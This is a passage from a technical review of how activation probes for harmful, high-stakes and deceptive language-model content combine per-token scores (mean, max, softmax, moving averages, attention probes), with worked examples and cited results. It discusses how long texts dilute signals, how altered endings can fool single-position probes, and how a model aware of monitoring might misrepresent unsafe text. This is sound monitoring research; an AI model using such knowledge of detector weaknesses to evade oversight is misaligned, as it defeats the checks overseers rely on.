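For a 1,000-token conversation and ten properties, each with a 30-token question, the first case requires processing more than 10,000 extra tokens, the second 1,300 and the third 300. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end lost little accuracy.

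Even the lightest version uses more computation than a plain probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that their suffix probe uses 3% of the main model's computation, while the smoothed token-by-token probe uses about 0.1% for similar accuracy. The suffix also delays the decision, because the model has to process it first. With a 30-token suffix, David and colleagues measured a delay of less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. The overhead grows if the detector checks a reply while the model is still writing it, since the model must process the suffix again for every check.

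Tillman and Mossing raise a different objection. The question reveals to the model that someone is monitoring it, and a model trained in the wrong way might then represent unsafe text as safe. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but a probe that adds nothing to the text cannot trigger it.

### A test for a single position

A builder can find out fairly cheaply whether one position will do:

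1. **Compare positions.** Train separate probes on the last word of the text and on each template token after it, and train a mean-pooled probe on the same data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicted whether a model would solve a problem, chose among the final template tokens by cross-validation in this way. Compare detection at the false positive rate the operator can accept, on texts that resemble real traffic.
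2. **Change the ending.** Add a harmless closing request to the harmful test texts, and typos to the last few words of all of them. The labels stay the same. If the single-token probe now misses many more cases than the pooled one, it was relying on how the texts happened to end.
3. **Try a question.** If one position fails either check, append a question that names the real classes, retrain and repeat both. Keep the question only if it beats the pooled probe by enough to pay for the extra tokens.

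## Combining token scores by a fixed rule

When one position is not enough, the alternative that takes the least compute is to score every token with the same linear probe and combine the scores with a fixed formula. The formula adds no parameters to train, but it changes which texts the detector flags.

### Five rules

Let s₁ to s_n be the logits of a text's n tokens, each computed as w·x_j + b. Most fixed rules in use are among these five:

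| Rule | Score of the text | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_n) / n | none |
| Max | the highest s_j | none |
| Softmax-weighted mean | a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n, where a_j = e^(s_j/φ) / (e^(s₁/φ) + … + e^(s_n/φ)) | temperature φ |
| Max of rolling means | the highest average of T neighbouring scores | window length T |
| Max of an exponential moving average (EMA) | the highest E_j, where E_j = αs_j + (1 − α)E_(j−1) and E₀ = 0 | update rate α |

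The mean counts every token equally. Since a linear probe gives the same result whether it averages scores or activations, the builder can average the activations first and store one vector per text for training. For a 1,000-token text with activations of 4,096 numbers, this stores 4,096 numbers instead of about four million. But scoring the tokens first also produces a heatmap of the words that raised the score, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

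Max keeps only the highest-scoring token. "Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest activation in each dimension and scoring the resulting vector. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and w is (1, 1). Both tokens score 0, so the highest token score is 0. The dimension-by-dimension maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6, although no token has that activation. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use this second version after a small trained layer so that different features can come from different tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* also uses it, so its good results with "max pooling" are little evidence that taking the highest token score works well.

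The softmax-weighted mean gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ controls how much more. The rule approaches the max at low temperatures and the mean at high ones. If one token scores five points more than another, it gets 148 times the weight at φ = 1 but only 2.7 times at φ = 5. Doubling every score changes the token weights exactly as halving φ would, so training can partly undo the builder's choice of φ by making the probe's own weights larger.

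The scores in this formula should be logits rather than probabilities. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) shows that because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no item can get more than 2.7 times the weight of another at φ = 1, and the rule behaves more like a plain mean as the number of items grows.

The last two rules are meant to detect a high-scoring stretch of text. A rolling mean gives equal weight to the tokens in its window and none to the rest. An EMA is a running average that gives gradually less weight to older tokens, so a token k steps back has (1 − α)^k times the weight of the current one. The latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight at α = 0.5, while the latest 22 carry 90% at α = 0.1.

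### How length hides a signal

Suppose a text ends with ten harmful tokens, which score +4 each, and every other token scores −1. If the text has 20 tokens, the mean is (40 − 10) / 20 = +1.5, a "yes". If it has 1,000 tokens, the mean is (40 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.95, a "no", although the harmful passage is the same. With these scores, the mean is positive only if harmful tokens make up more than a fifth of the text, so the verdict changes once the text is longer than 50 tokens. This loss of a short signal among irrelevant tokens is called dilution.

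The third text is harmless and has 1,000 tokens. One token, perhaps an alarming word in an innocent sentence, scores +4.5 and the rest score −1. The table applies every rule to all three texts. If a text is shorter than the rolling window, the rolling-window rule averages the whole text.

| Rule | Harmful, 20 tokens | Harmful, 1,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
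| Max | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 2.66 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| Rolling mean, T = 10 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.45 |
| Rolling mean, T = 40 | 1.50 | 0.25 | −0.86 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.26 | −0.10 |

Max detects the harmful passage at any length, but it gives the harmless text an even higher score, so no threshold can separate the two. The EMA with α = 0.5 also gives a false alarm at the default threshold of zero. Raising the threshold to 3 would fix that, because the harmful texts score 4. With α = 0.1, the harmless text's average stays below zero. It is highest at the first token, at −0.10, because it starts at 0 and then falls towards −1. The stray token later raises it only to −0.45.

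A similar repair wouldn't be reliable for the mean. A threshold of −0.97 would separate the long harmful text from the harmless one, but their scores differ by only 0.04. Real harmless texts have different average scores, and if those averages varied by even a tenth of a point, the variation would hide the difference.

The softmax rule at φ = 1 works on 1,000 tokens, but dilution would bring its score for the harmful text below zero at just under 6,000 tokens. At φ = 5, the rule is barely better than the mean.

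The ten-token rolling mean does best here because its window is the same length as the harmful passage. A 40-token window also includes 30 harmless tokens, so its mean is only 0.25. If the ten harmful tokens were scattered more than ten tokens apart, no ten-token window would contain more than one of them, and the highest mean would be −0.5. A builder should therefore choose a window about as long as the shortest passage the detector has to catch, and use a different rule if the evidence comes in isolated tokens.

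### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared four of these rules, all but the EMA, with a last-token probe and an attention probe, which learns its token weights. They used the probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as ones where a user asks for investment or medical advice, from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

The training set had about 8,000 short synthetic texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o invented pairs of situations with the same topic and kind of people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another teacher's pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous texts and those dominated by telltale words such as "crisis" or "minor".

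They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which differ considerably from the training texts:

| Test set | Content | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 23 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 276 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 |
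| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving software tools | 804 |

The training texts averaged 99 tokens. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. When the researchers labelled samples by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and one another's 78% of the time.

The attention, softmax and mean probes performed best, with similar scores, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues used the attention probe for most later experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on the development data, but the softmax probe did slightly better on the test data. The max and rolling-mean probes were weaker overall, though they nearly matched the best three on the conversations between doctors and patients.

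McKenzie and colleagues think the best three did well because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens, and only these three rules use them all. In the conversations between doctors and patients, the stakes may depend more on particular words. The settings probably mattered too. The softmax probe used φ = 5, which keeps its result close to the mean unless the scores vary widely. The rolling mean used a 40-token window, which is longer than the average Aya prompt.

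With few training examples, the mean was the strongest rule. The softmax and attention probes needed more data to overtake it. Softmax likely needed more because it weights tokens by its own scores, which are unreliable early in training or when data is scarce. Extra learned weights can't be the reason, since softmax has exactly as many as the mean.

The differences between the best rules were small compared with the room for improvement. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe had a detection rate of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. By average AUROC, the probes matched monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The attention probe's average AUROC varied only modestly with the model under it, from 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B to 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B.

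Better training data helped more than changing the rule for combining scores. On four test sets that had separate development examples, adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. Someone who has a working mean probe will probably gain more from labelling a few dozen real conversations than from switching to softmax.

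### Long texts and concentrated evidence

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares mean and softmax probes on the same six high-stakes test sets and on requests for help with chemical weapons. Exchanges in the weapons data average about 3,000 tokens, ten times as many as the high-stakes examples. The paper's softmax rule has no temperature setting, which is equivalent to φ = 1. The table averages log-space AUROC over the six high-stakes sets and over seven comparisons of chemical-weapons requests with different kinds of harmless text.

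| Model | High-stakes, mean | High-stakes, softmax | Chemical, mean | Chemical, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Softmax and the mean tie on high-stakes conversations, and softmax is clearly better on chemical weapons. This looks like dilution, which harms the mean when only a small share of the tokens is relevant. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Among the high-stakes sets, softmax beat the mean on the 23-token Aya prompts and lost to it on the 785-token medical reports, with all three models. A report on a serious illness may mention it in every paragraph, so the evidence grows with the text.

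The mean also did badly when harmless texts shared the subject of the harmful ones. On Llama, its log-space AUROC was 0.56 against random harmless conversations and 0.31 against harmless conversations about chemistry. Softmax's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66. The mean may mostly reflect a text's subject, since the harmful request takes up only a few sentences.

Researchers who detect sounds faced the same problem earlier, because their labels often cover a whole recording. In *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022), max pooling worked well for brief sounds such as cutlery and typing, and averaging worked well for lasting ones such as a large vehicle. Someone building a text detector can likewise consider whether the property usually runs through the whole text, like the stakes of a medical report, or appears in one place, like a request for a nerve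 agent.

Rules that favour the highest scores have their own weakness, because a stray token can raise the score of a harmless text. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, including crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions. All the probes did worse on these than on the other biology tests. One that emphasised the highest-scoring stretches flagged a request from a novelist who wanted a name for a fictional disease and had thought of "Neo-Ebola". A language model fine-tuned as a classifier had similar trouble, so better pooling can solve only part of the problem.

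### Training with one rule and using another

The rule for combining tokens can differ between training and use. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reused activations, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on averaged activations and compared two ways of using them. The mean probe scored the average activation of a new prompt. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe applied the same kind of learned weights to every token, converted each score to a probability, and took the highest value of the EMA of those probabilities, with α = 0.5.

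The training data consisted of about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half asked for information about building biological weapons and half were harmless. The researchers altered many of them using jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had successfully used to get a harmful answer from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous.

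For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained four smaller language models as classifiers, which take roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model. By log-space AUROC, the mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, and the EMA probe came between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The two probes were trained in the same way, so the EMA probe's whole improvement over the mean probe came from how it combined token scores at inference.

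The activations contained more useful information than either linear probe extracted. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which by an illustrative estimate uses 4.25% of the main model's compute. It performed about as well as the 25% classifier, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. None of these detectors was tested against attacks designed to defeat it specifically, and such attacks might change the ranking.

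Training on the mean and then searching for a peak makes sense because the rule affects which activations the probe learns from. In logistic regression, a text changes w in proportion to its error times the activation that the rule passes on. Under max, that activation comes from a single token. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions for Sound Event* (2018) points out that a detector trained with max learns from only one moment in a recording, even if the sound occurs several times, and may miss the other occurrences. At the start of training, the top-scoring token may also be unrelated to the label.

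The mean counts every token equally, so ten harmful tokens in a text of 1,000 supply only 1% of the average. Fujikawa and Sato analyse a version of max pooling that takes the maximum of each dimension separately. They find that if the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing, its training signal is stronger than the mean's by a factor proportional to the text's length divided by the number of informative tokens, which is on the order of 100 in this example. Their detector, which looks for factual errors in a model's answers, outperformed probes that read one fixed position by a larger margin on long answers. This supports reading many tokens but doesn't show whether max or the mean is better.

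Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, ran into both problems when they trained probes to recognise the topic, theme and style of short stories in very small language models. Averaging did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. A softmax rule with learned token weights often concentrated its weight on a single token.

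A practical compromise is to train with the mean on short texts, where the harmful part makes up much of the average, and switch to a rolling mean or an EMA for long ones. This is possible because a linear probe can score a single activation as easily as an average. But single activations vary much more than the averages the probe was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues penalised large weights 100 times more strongly in probes trained on averages than in last-token probes, because weaker penalties could cause numerical problems when the probes trained on averages scored individual tokens.

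The switch doesn't always help. Sadeghi and Becker also tried computing directions from averaged activations and scoring each text by its highest-scoring token. In their tests on truthfulness and sentiment, this was never better than reading the last token. Their texts were short, so there was little dilution.

Searching for a peak also produces more false alarms as texts get longer, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. Suppose that one harmless token in 1,000 exceeds it, independently of the others. Under max, the detector would flag 2% of harmless 20-token texts and 63% of harmless 1,000-token texts. To keep the rate at 1% for the longer texts, only about one harmless token in 100,000 could exceed the threshold. Neighbouring scores are not independent, and smoothing removes many isolated peaks, but false alarms still become more common as texts get longer.

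Kramár and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested both rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied the EMA to raw logits, with α = 0.5. In multi-turn conversations, the mean probe missed 63% of attacks and the EMA probe missed 5%. But the EMA probe also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean probe. On inputs of up to about a million tokens, the mean probe missed 99% of attacks, while the EMA probe missed 2% and flagged 14% of harmless traffic. The EMA probe was worse overall, with a weighted test error of 8.6% against 6.2% for the mean probe, because this measure penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

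A slower EMA may reduce these false alarms. He et al. tried α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, with probes trained on short windows of text. Performance was best at 0.1 and fell with each increase, on both biological and chemical tests. Cunningham et al. had found 0.5 best in preliminary experiments with a different model and training method. The builder therefore has to tune α and the threshold together, on harmless texts as long as those the detector will be used on. A threshold chosen for the mean score won't give the same false positive rate when applied to the peak score.

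## Learning which tokens to weigh: attention probes and the size of their heads

In a softmax-weighted mean, a token's score also sets its weight, so an alarming word in a harmless text gets both a high score and extra weight. An attention probe learns the score and the weight separately. The smallest version adds one vector to a linear probe, but some designs copy a transformer's whole attention block and have thousands of times as many trained parameters.

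### A query for the weight and a value for the score

The smallest attention probe has one head, which consists of a query vector q and a value vector v, each with d numbers. It handles a text in four steps:

1. Compute a query logit for each token: ℓ_j = q·x_j
2. Turn the query logits into weights: a_j = e^(ℓ_j) / (e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_n))
3. Score each token: s_j = v·x_j
4. Add up the weighted scores and the constant: z = a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n + b

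The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head's output always lies between its lowest and highest token scores. A probe with several heads has a separate q and v for each head and adds their outputs. Kramár and colleagues use the same formula but first pass the activations through a small neural network.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text, ten harmful tokens score +4 and the other 990 score −1. The table shows how the result depends on the logit that the query gives the ten harmful tokens when it gives the others a logit of 0.

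| Query logit of the ten harmful tokens | Their share of the weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.95 |
| 3 | 17% | −0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 92% | 3.59 |

At a logit of 5, each harmful token has e⁵ = 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The ten harmful tokens have a combined weight of 1,484, against 990 for the harmless ones. They therefore get 60% of the total weight, and the output is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2. Dilution still occurs, since the same head would output about zero on a text of 6,000 tokens.

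The softmax-weighted mean with φ = 1 also gave 2.00 on this text, because the two kinds of token differ by five points in score. That rule is an attention probe with its query fixed at v/φ. In the harmless text with one stray token at +4.5, it gives the stray token 245 times the weight of each neighbour, and the text scores 0.08, a false alarm. A probe with a learned query, trained on enough innocent uses of alarming words, may learn to give that token a query logit of 0, which lowers the text's score to −0.99. It can learn this only if the token's activation differs between innocent and harmful uses.

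A transformer's own attention takes much more computation than an attention probe. Each attention head in the transformer computes a query from every token's activation and compares it with all tokens up to that point, which makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens. An attention probe has one fixed query per head for all texts, so each head makes 1,000 comparisons. The probe also produces one number for the text instead of a new vector for each token.

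### Mean pooling and last-token reading as special cases

If q is all zeros, every token gets the weight 1/n and the probe is a mean probe. To read only the last token, the probe needs some information about position. In a 2025 study of attention probes, the non-profit research group EleutherAI added this information by giving each head one more trained number, c, and adding c × j to the query logit of the token at position j. With q at zero, each token then has e^c times the weight of the token before it. In a long text, a positive c gives the last token 1 − e^(−c) of the total weight, which is 63% for c = 1 and 99.3% for c = 5. A negative c gives more weight to the start of the text.

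This position bias can behave differently on texts longer than the training texts. At c = 0.02, the first token of a 100-token text still has 14% of the last token's weight, so the head uses the whole text. In a 10,000-token text, the same head would put 98% of its weight on the last 200 tokens unless the query logits outweighed the bias. A probe trained on short texts but meant for long ones may do better without the bias.

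That these special cases exist doesn't mean that training will find them when they are best. For each text, gradient descent changes the query logit of token j by an amount proportional to

(y − p) × a_j × (s_j − s̄)

where s̄ is the head's current average. If a harmful text scores too low, tokens that score above the average gain weight and the rest lose it. The value vector meanwhile changes in proportion to (y − p) times the weighted average of the activations, so it learns mostly from tokens that already have large weights. The query and the value therefore depend on each other, and an early mistake in one can mislead the other.

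EleutherAI starts all queries at zero and all values at random. Each head begins as a mean probe with a random direction, so every token contributes to the first updates. The random values also make the heads differ from the start, because identical heads would get identical updates and stay identical.

Unlike a linear probe, an attention probe can also get stuck in a local minimum during training, so two training runs can end with different probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore trains each attention probe from three random starts and averages the three scores.

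Attention probes also need more storage to train. A mean probe can train on one stored average per text, but an attention probe needs every token's activation because its token weights change during training. For 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, with d = 4,096 and two bytes per number, the attention probe needs about 82 gigabytes and the mean probe about 82 megabytes.

### From tissue slides to language models

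The idea is older than language-model probes. In multiple-instance learning, each training example is a bag of items with one label for the whole bag, much like a text with a single label. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) replaced the usual mean or maximum with a trained weighted average. Its query logit is w·tanh(Vh), where h is an item's vector, V is a trained matrix with 64 to 256 rows and w is a trained vector. The paper cites earlier uses of attention for such problems, including one from 2014 on text.

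They tested the method on microscope images of tissue, which they cut into small patches. On 100 colon images, the task was to detect a type of cell from which colon cancer originates. Attention had an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for averaging the patches' vectors and 0.918 for taking their maximum. On 58 breast cancer images, attention showed no clear gain over averaging. Two versions of attention had AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.799, and averaging had 0.796.

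In another test, a bag of handwritten digits counted as positive if it contained a 9. Attention had its largest lead when there were few training bags, and all the methods did about equally well when there were enough. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found instead that the mean did best with little data. Averaging is a good starting point when the evidence runs through the whole text, but not when one item in a hundred decides the label.

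Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, applied nearly the same formula to frozen language models, including the first GPT, to find out what grammatical information the activations hold. To test whether a model represents "strawberry ice cream" as the thing eaten, their probe computed a softmax-weighted average over the tokens of that phrase. They took this pooling method from a 2017 system for working out which phrases refer to the same thing. The researchers picked the phrase in advance, so the probe only had to weigh a few tokens.

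Attention probes date back to at least 2023. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-2-13B with one query vector, a softmax over tokens and a linear score of the weighted average, which is the one-head probe described above. *In-Context Probing*, from the same year, also tested an attention probe. EleutherAI names a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues as the earliest use it knows of, and Kramár and colleagues also credit that paper. The 2025 work mainly added the use of several heads, which Kramár and colleagues credit to EleutherAI's Shabalin and Belrose.

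CH-Wang and colleagues used probes to find hallucinations, which they defined as statements that the source text in the prompt did not support. Annotators had marked the unsupported words. At each token, the attention probe averaged over the whole response so far, while a linear probe read only the current token. The probes were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, with partial credit for overlapping passages. The attention probe scored 0.54 on news summaries and 0.79 on dialogue, compared with 0.52 and 0.77 for the linear probe. Both scored 0.54 on restaurant descriptions. Both probes were trained on labels that already marked which tokens mattered, so learning a query could add little.

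### Attention against fixed pooling

EleutherAI compared last-token, mean and attention probes on texts that each had only one label. It used two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and tested three layers of each. One group of eleven datasets, which EleutherAI calls MOSAIC, includes news articles, questions to a bank, computer code and jailbreak prompts. The other group, Neurons in a Haystack, comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues. EleutherAI trained the probes on 80% of each dataset, chose the strength of the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%.

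On MOSAIC, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with one head had mixed results against mean probes, while those with eight heads mostly beat them, though some of that lead depended on the optimiser. On the Haystack datasets, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. One-head attention probes also beat mean probes there. An attention probe can use its position bias to read only the last token, but even with eight heads it was not clearly better than a last-token probe.

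EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match whichever of the two simpler probes works better on the dataset. This helps a builder who doesn't know where in a text the evidence will be, but trying both simpler probes gives much the same result. Most of these tasks involve sorting texts by subject or a similar property, and accuracy on them is a poor guide to detection at a 1% false positive rate.

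*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* studies a task closer to a detector's. It trained last-token, mean and one-head attention probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on data unlike the training data. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic-regression version of each probe.

| Test | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same answer, honest or deceptive context | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
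| Deception: characters with a reason to lie | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy: arithmetic claims | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Attention ranks first or second in every row, while the mean and last-token probes each rank last at least once. The differences between attention and the better of those two are small, and the top row uses only 54 examples. The study also penalised large weights differently in attention probes than in the other two, so the gaps may not all be due to pooling.

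The attention probe's advantage shrank on real conversations. On held-out prompts from the synthetic high-stakes set, it detected 94% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 86% for the mean probe and 68% for the last-token probe. On real conversations, the attention probe detected 7% and the other two detected 5% each, so testing only on synthetic prompts would have overstated the benefit of attention. None of the three probes would be usable at that threshold.

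The largest gains for attention come from Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. They trained probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model would answer a question wrongly. The task covered three question-answering datasets and five models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, AUROC changed as follows:

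| Dataset | Mean pooling | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 |

The attention probe beat the mean probe in 14 of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. But the mean probe read the model's last layer, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were often the most informative, so a mean probe at a better layer might have narrowed the gap. They also found that attention had no advantage on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

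Research on image models, whose tokens are patches of a picture, suggests one reason why the gain varies so much. Psomas and colleagues compared a linear probe with a 32-query attention probe on many of these models. For DINOv2, which learns a summary of the whole image as well as features of its parts, the attention probe raised accuracy on 1,000 image categories by less than one point. It added 13.6 points for SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, and 24.3 for DiT, which generates images. Attention helped most where training did not reward gathering information in one place. Similarly, a language model gathers the information it needs to predict the next word at the last token, and leaves other information at earlier tokens.

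### Why several heads can do more than one

A single head can't recognise a combination of two signs. Suppose a detector should flag only emails that pose as a bank and also ask for a password. One head can learn to give large weights to both kinds of passage, each with a score of 3. But the head outputs an average, which is about 3 whether an email has one sign or both. Changing the scores doesn't help, because the average for an email with both signs always lies between the outputs for emails with only one.

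With two heads, one can attend to the bank and the other to the request. If each head produces about 3 when its sign is present and about 0 otherwise, a constant of b = −4 gives a total of 2 when both signs are present, −1 when only one is, and −4 when neither is. One head is enough if the language model has already combined the two signs, which it may have done, since the activation at "password" can reflect a bank's name earlier in the email.

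In EleutherAI's tests, going from one head to two improved accuracy about as much as going from two to eight, so each additional head helped less. The gains also flattened in the image models, where a probe by Psomas and colleagues reached 75.1% with 12 queries and 75.6% with 64.

A probe with several heads has no single direction, because each head has its own value vector. Anyone who wants to steer the model with the probe, or colour each word by its score, has to pick one head or combine them.

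### Which matrices a head can do without

A head as described here has 2d weights. A transformer's attention block has four matrices of d × d numbers, for queries, keys, values and output. At d = 4,096, the sizes are:

| Design | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 |
| Attention probe, one head | 8,192 |
| Attention probe, eight heads | 65,536 |
| Full query, key, value and output matrices | 67,108,864 |

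Someone who builds a probe from a standard software library may get the 67 million without wanting them. With a learned query, most of them are redundant, as Psomas and colleagues show for the query and key matrices. A standard head starts from a learned vector u, multiplies it by a query matrix W_Q, multiplies each activation by a key matrix W_K, and compares the results:

ℓ_j = (W_K x_j)·(W_Q u) = x_j·(W_Kᵀ W_Q u)

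The expression in the last bracket doesn't depend on the text. After training it is a fixed vector of d numbers, so the probe can learn that vector, q, directly. The same step removes the other two matrices from a detector with a single output. Let x̄ be the weighted average of the activations, and let o stand for everything after the value matrix W_V. The final score is then o·(W_V x̄), which equals (W_Vᵀ o)·x̄, so the probe can learn the value vector v = W_Vᵀ o directly. This holds for each head separately, so eight pairs of q and v can compute anything that eight standard heads with learned queries can, with about a thousandth of the weights.

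Psomas and colleagues tested which parts of an attention probe can be removed, using the image model MAE ViT-B (d = 768). In standard multi-head attention, each head has a short query, and the key matrix lets that query draw on the whole activation. Removing the key matrix but keeping the queries short limits each query to a slice of the activation.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One head, with key matrix | 71.8% |
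| One head, without key matrix | 71.7% |
| Twelve heads, with key matrix | 75.1% |
| Twelve heads, without key matrix, each query sees a slice | 72.9% |
| Twelve full-length queries, without key matrix | 75.1% |
| Twelve full-length queries, without key or value matrix | 72.1% |

Full-length queries can replace the key matrix without changing what the probe can compute. The twelve-query probe with a value matrix has 1.36 million weights, including the classifier for 1,000 categories, compared with 1.95 million for the version with a key matrix. It also outperformed a full transformer block used as a probe, with less than a tenth of the computation.

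A text detector doesn't necessarily need a value matrix, despite the drop to 72.1%. An image classifier computes 1,000 category scores from a whole vector of features, and without the matrix each query can again pass on only a slice. A detector with one output needs only one number per head, and a full-length v computes it from the entire activation. The same algebra applies to text, but the image accuracies don't show how many heads a text detector needs, so that has to be tested.

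### Does a larger attention module detect more?

The algebra only covers fixed queries. In self-attention each token has its own query, so a probe with a self-attention layer can compare tokens with one another before it pools them. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested whether this is worth its size. Their probes pool twice, first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers, and they compared three ways of doing so:

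- **Fixed pooling** takes the mean or the maximum and adds only a classifier of a few thousand weights.
- **A scoring gate** learns one vector per layer, which gives each token its weight, and one more vector to weigh the layers. On Llama-3.2-3B it has about 100,000 weights.
- **Self-attention** adds a small attention block for each layer and another across layers, 35 million weights in all, and then takes a mean or maximum.

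The table shows F1 in per cent for detecting toxic prompts (ToxicChat) and harmful ones (WildGuardMix).

| Test | Fixed pooling | Gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

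Self-attention scored highest every time, and its lead over the gate was largest when the test data differed from the training data. On sentiment in film reviews, the two were nearly equal, with 95.2% accuracy for self-attention and 95.1% for the gate. On a task that required distinguishing several emotions, fixed pooling reached only 69.2%, compared with 84.6% for the gate and 87.7% for self-attention.

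The number of weights doesn't seem to explain why the large heads did well in these results. Meyoyan and Del Corro also varied the self-attention probe from 18 million to 283 million weights. On ToxicChat, F1 stayed between 82.8 and 84.5 with no trend, and the 35-million-weight version scored best.

The gate is also weaker than the attention probes described so far. It passes each query logit through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In the example with ten harmful tokens among 1,000, the gate could give those ten at most 7% of the weight, which would make the output −0.65. Ilse and colleagues also use tanh, but they then multiply by a trained vector, so their logits can go outside that range. The gate also has only one set of token weights per layer.

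Meyoyan and Del Corro did not test a design between the gate and self-attention that uses several full-length queries with no limit on their logits. Eight such heads would need about 49,000 weights for one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether self-attention leads because it compares tokens with one another, has several heads or can concentrate weight on a few tokens. The gate's lead over fixed pooling is just as hard to interpret, because the gate also learns which layers to use, while fixed pooling treats all 29 sets of activations alike.

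The one practical advantage of self-attention was that its results varied little across about 100 training configurations on ToxicChat. Results for the gate and fixed pooling ranged from very poor to good, depending mostly on the learning rate, so a builder who tries only one or two settings may see a larger gap between self-attention and the simpler probes than exists. But the larger self-attention probe was slower than the gate. Llama-3.2-3B took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token without a probe, 31 with the gate and 40 with self-attention.

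### What the weights reveal about where the signal is

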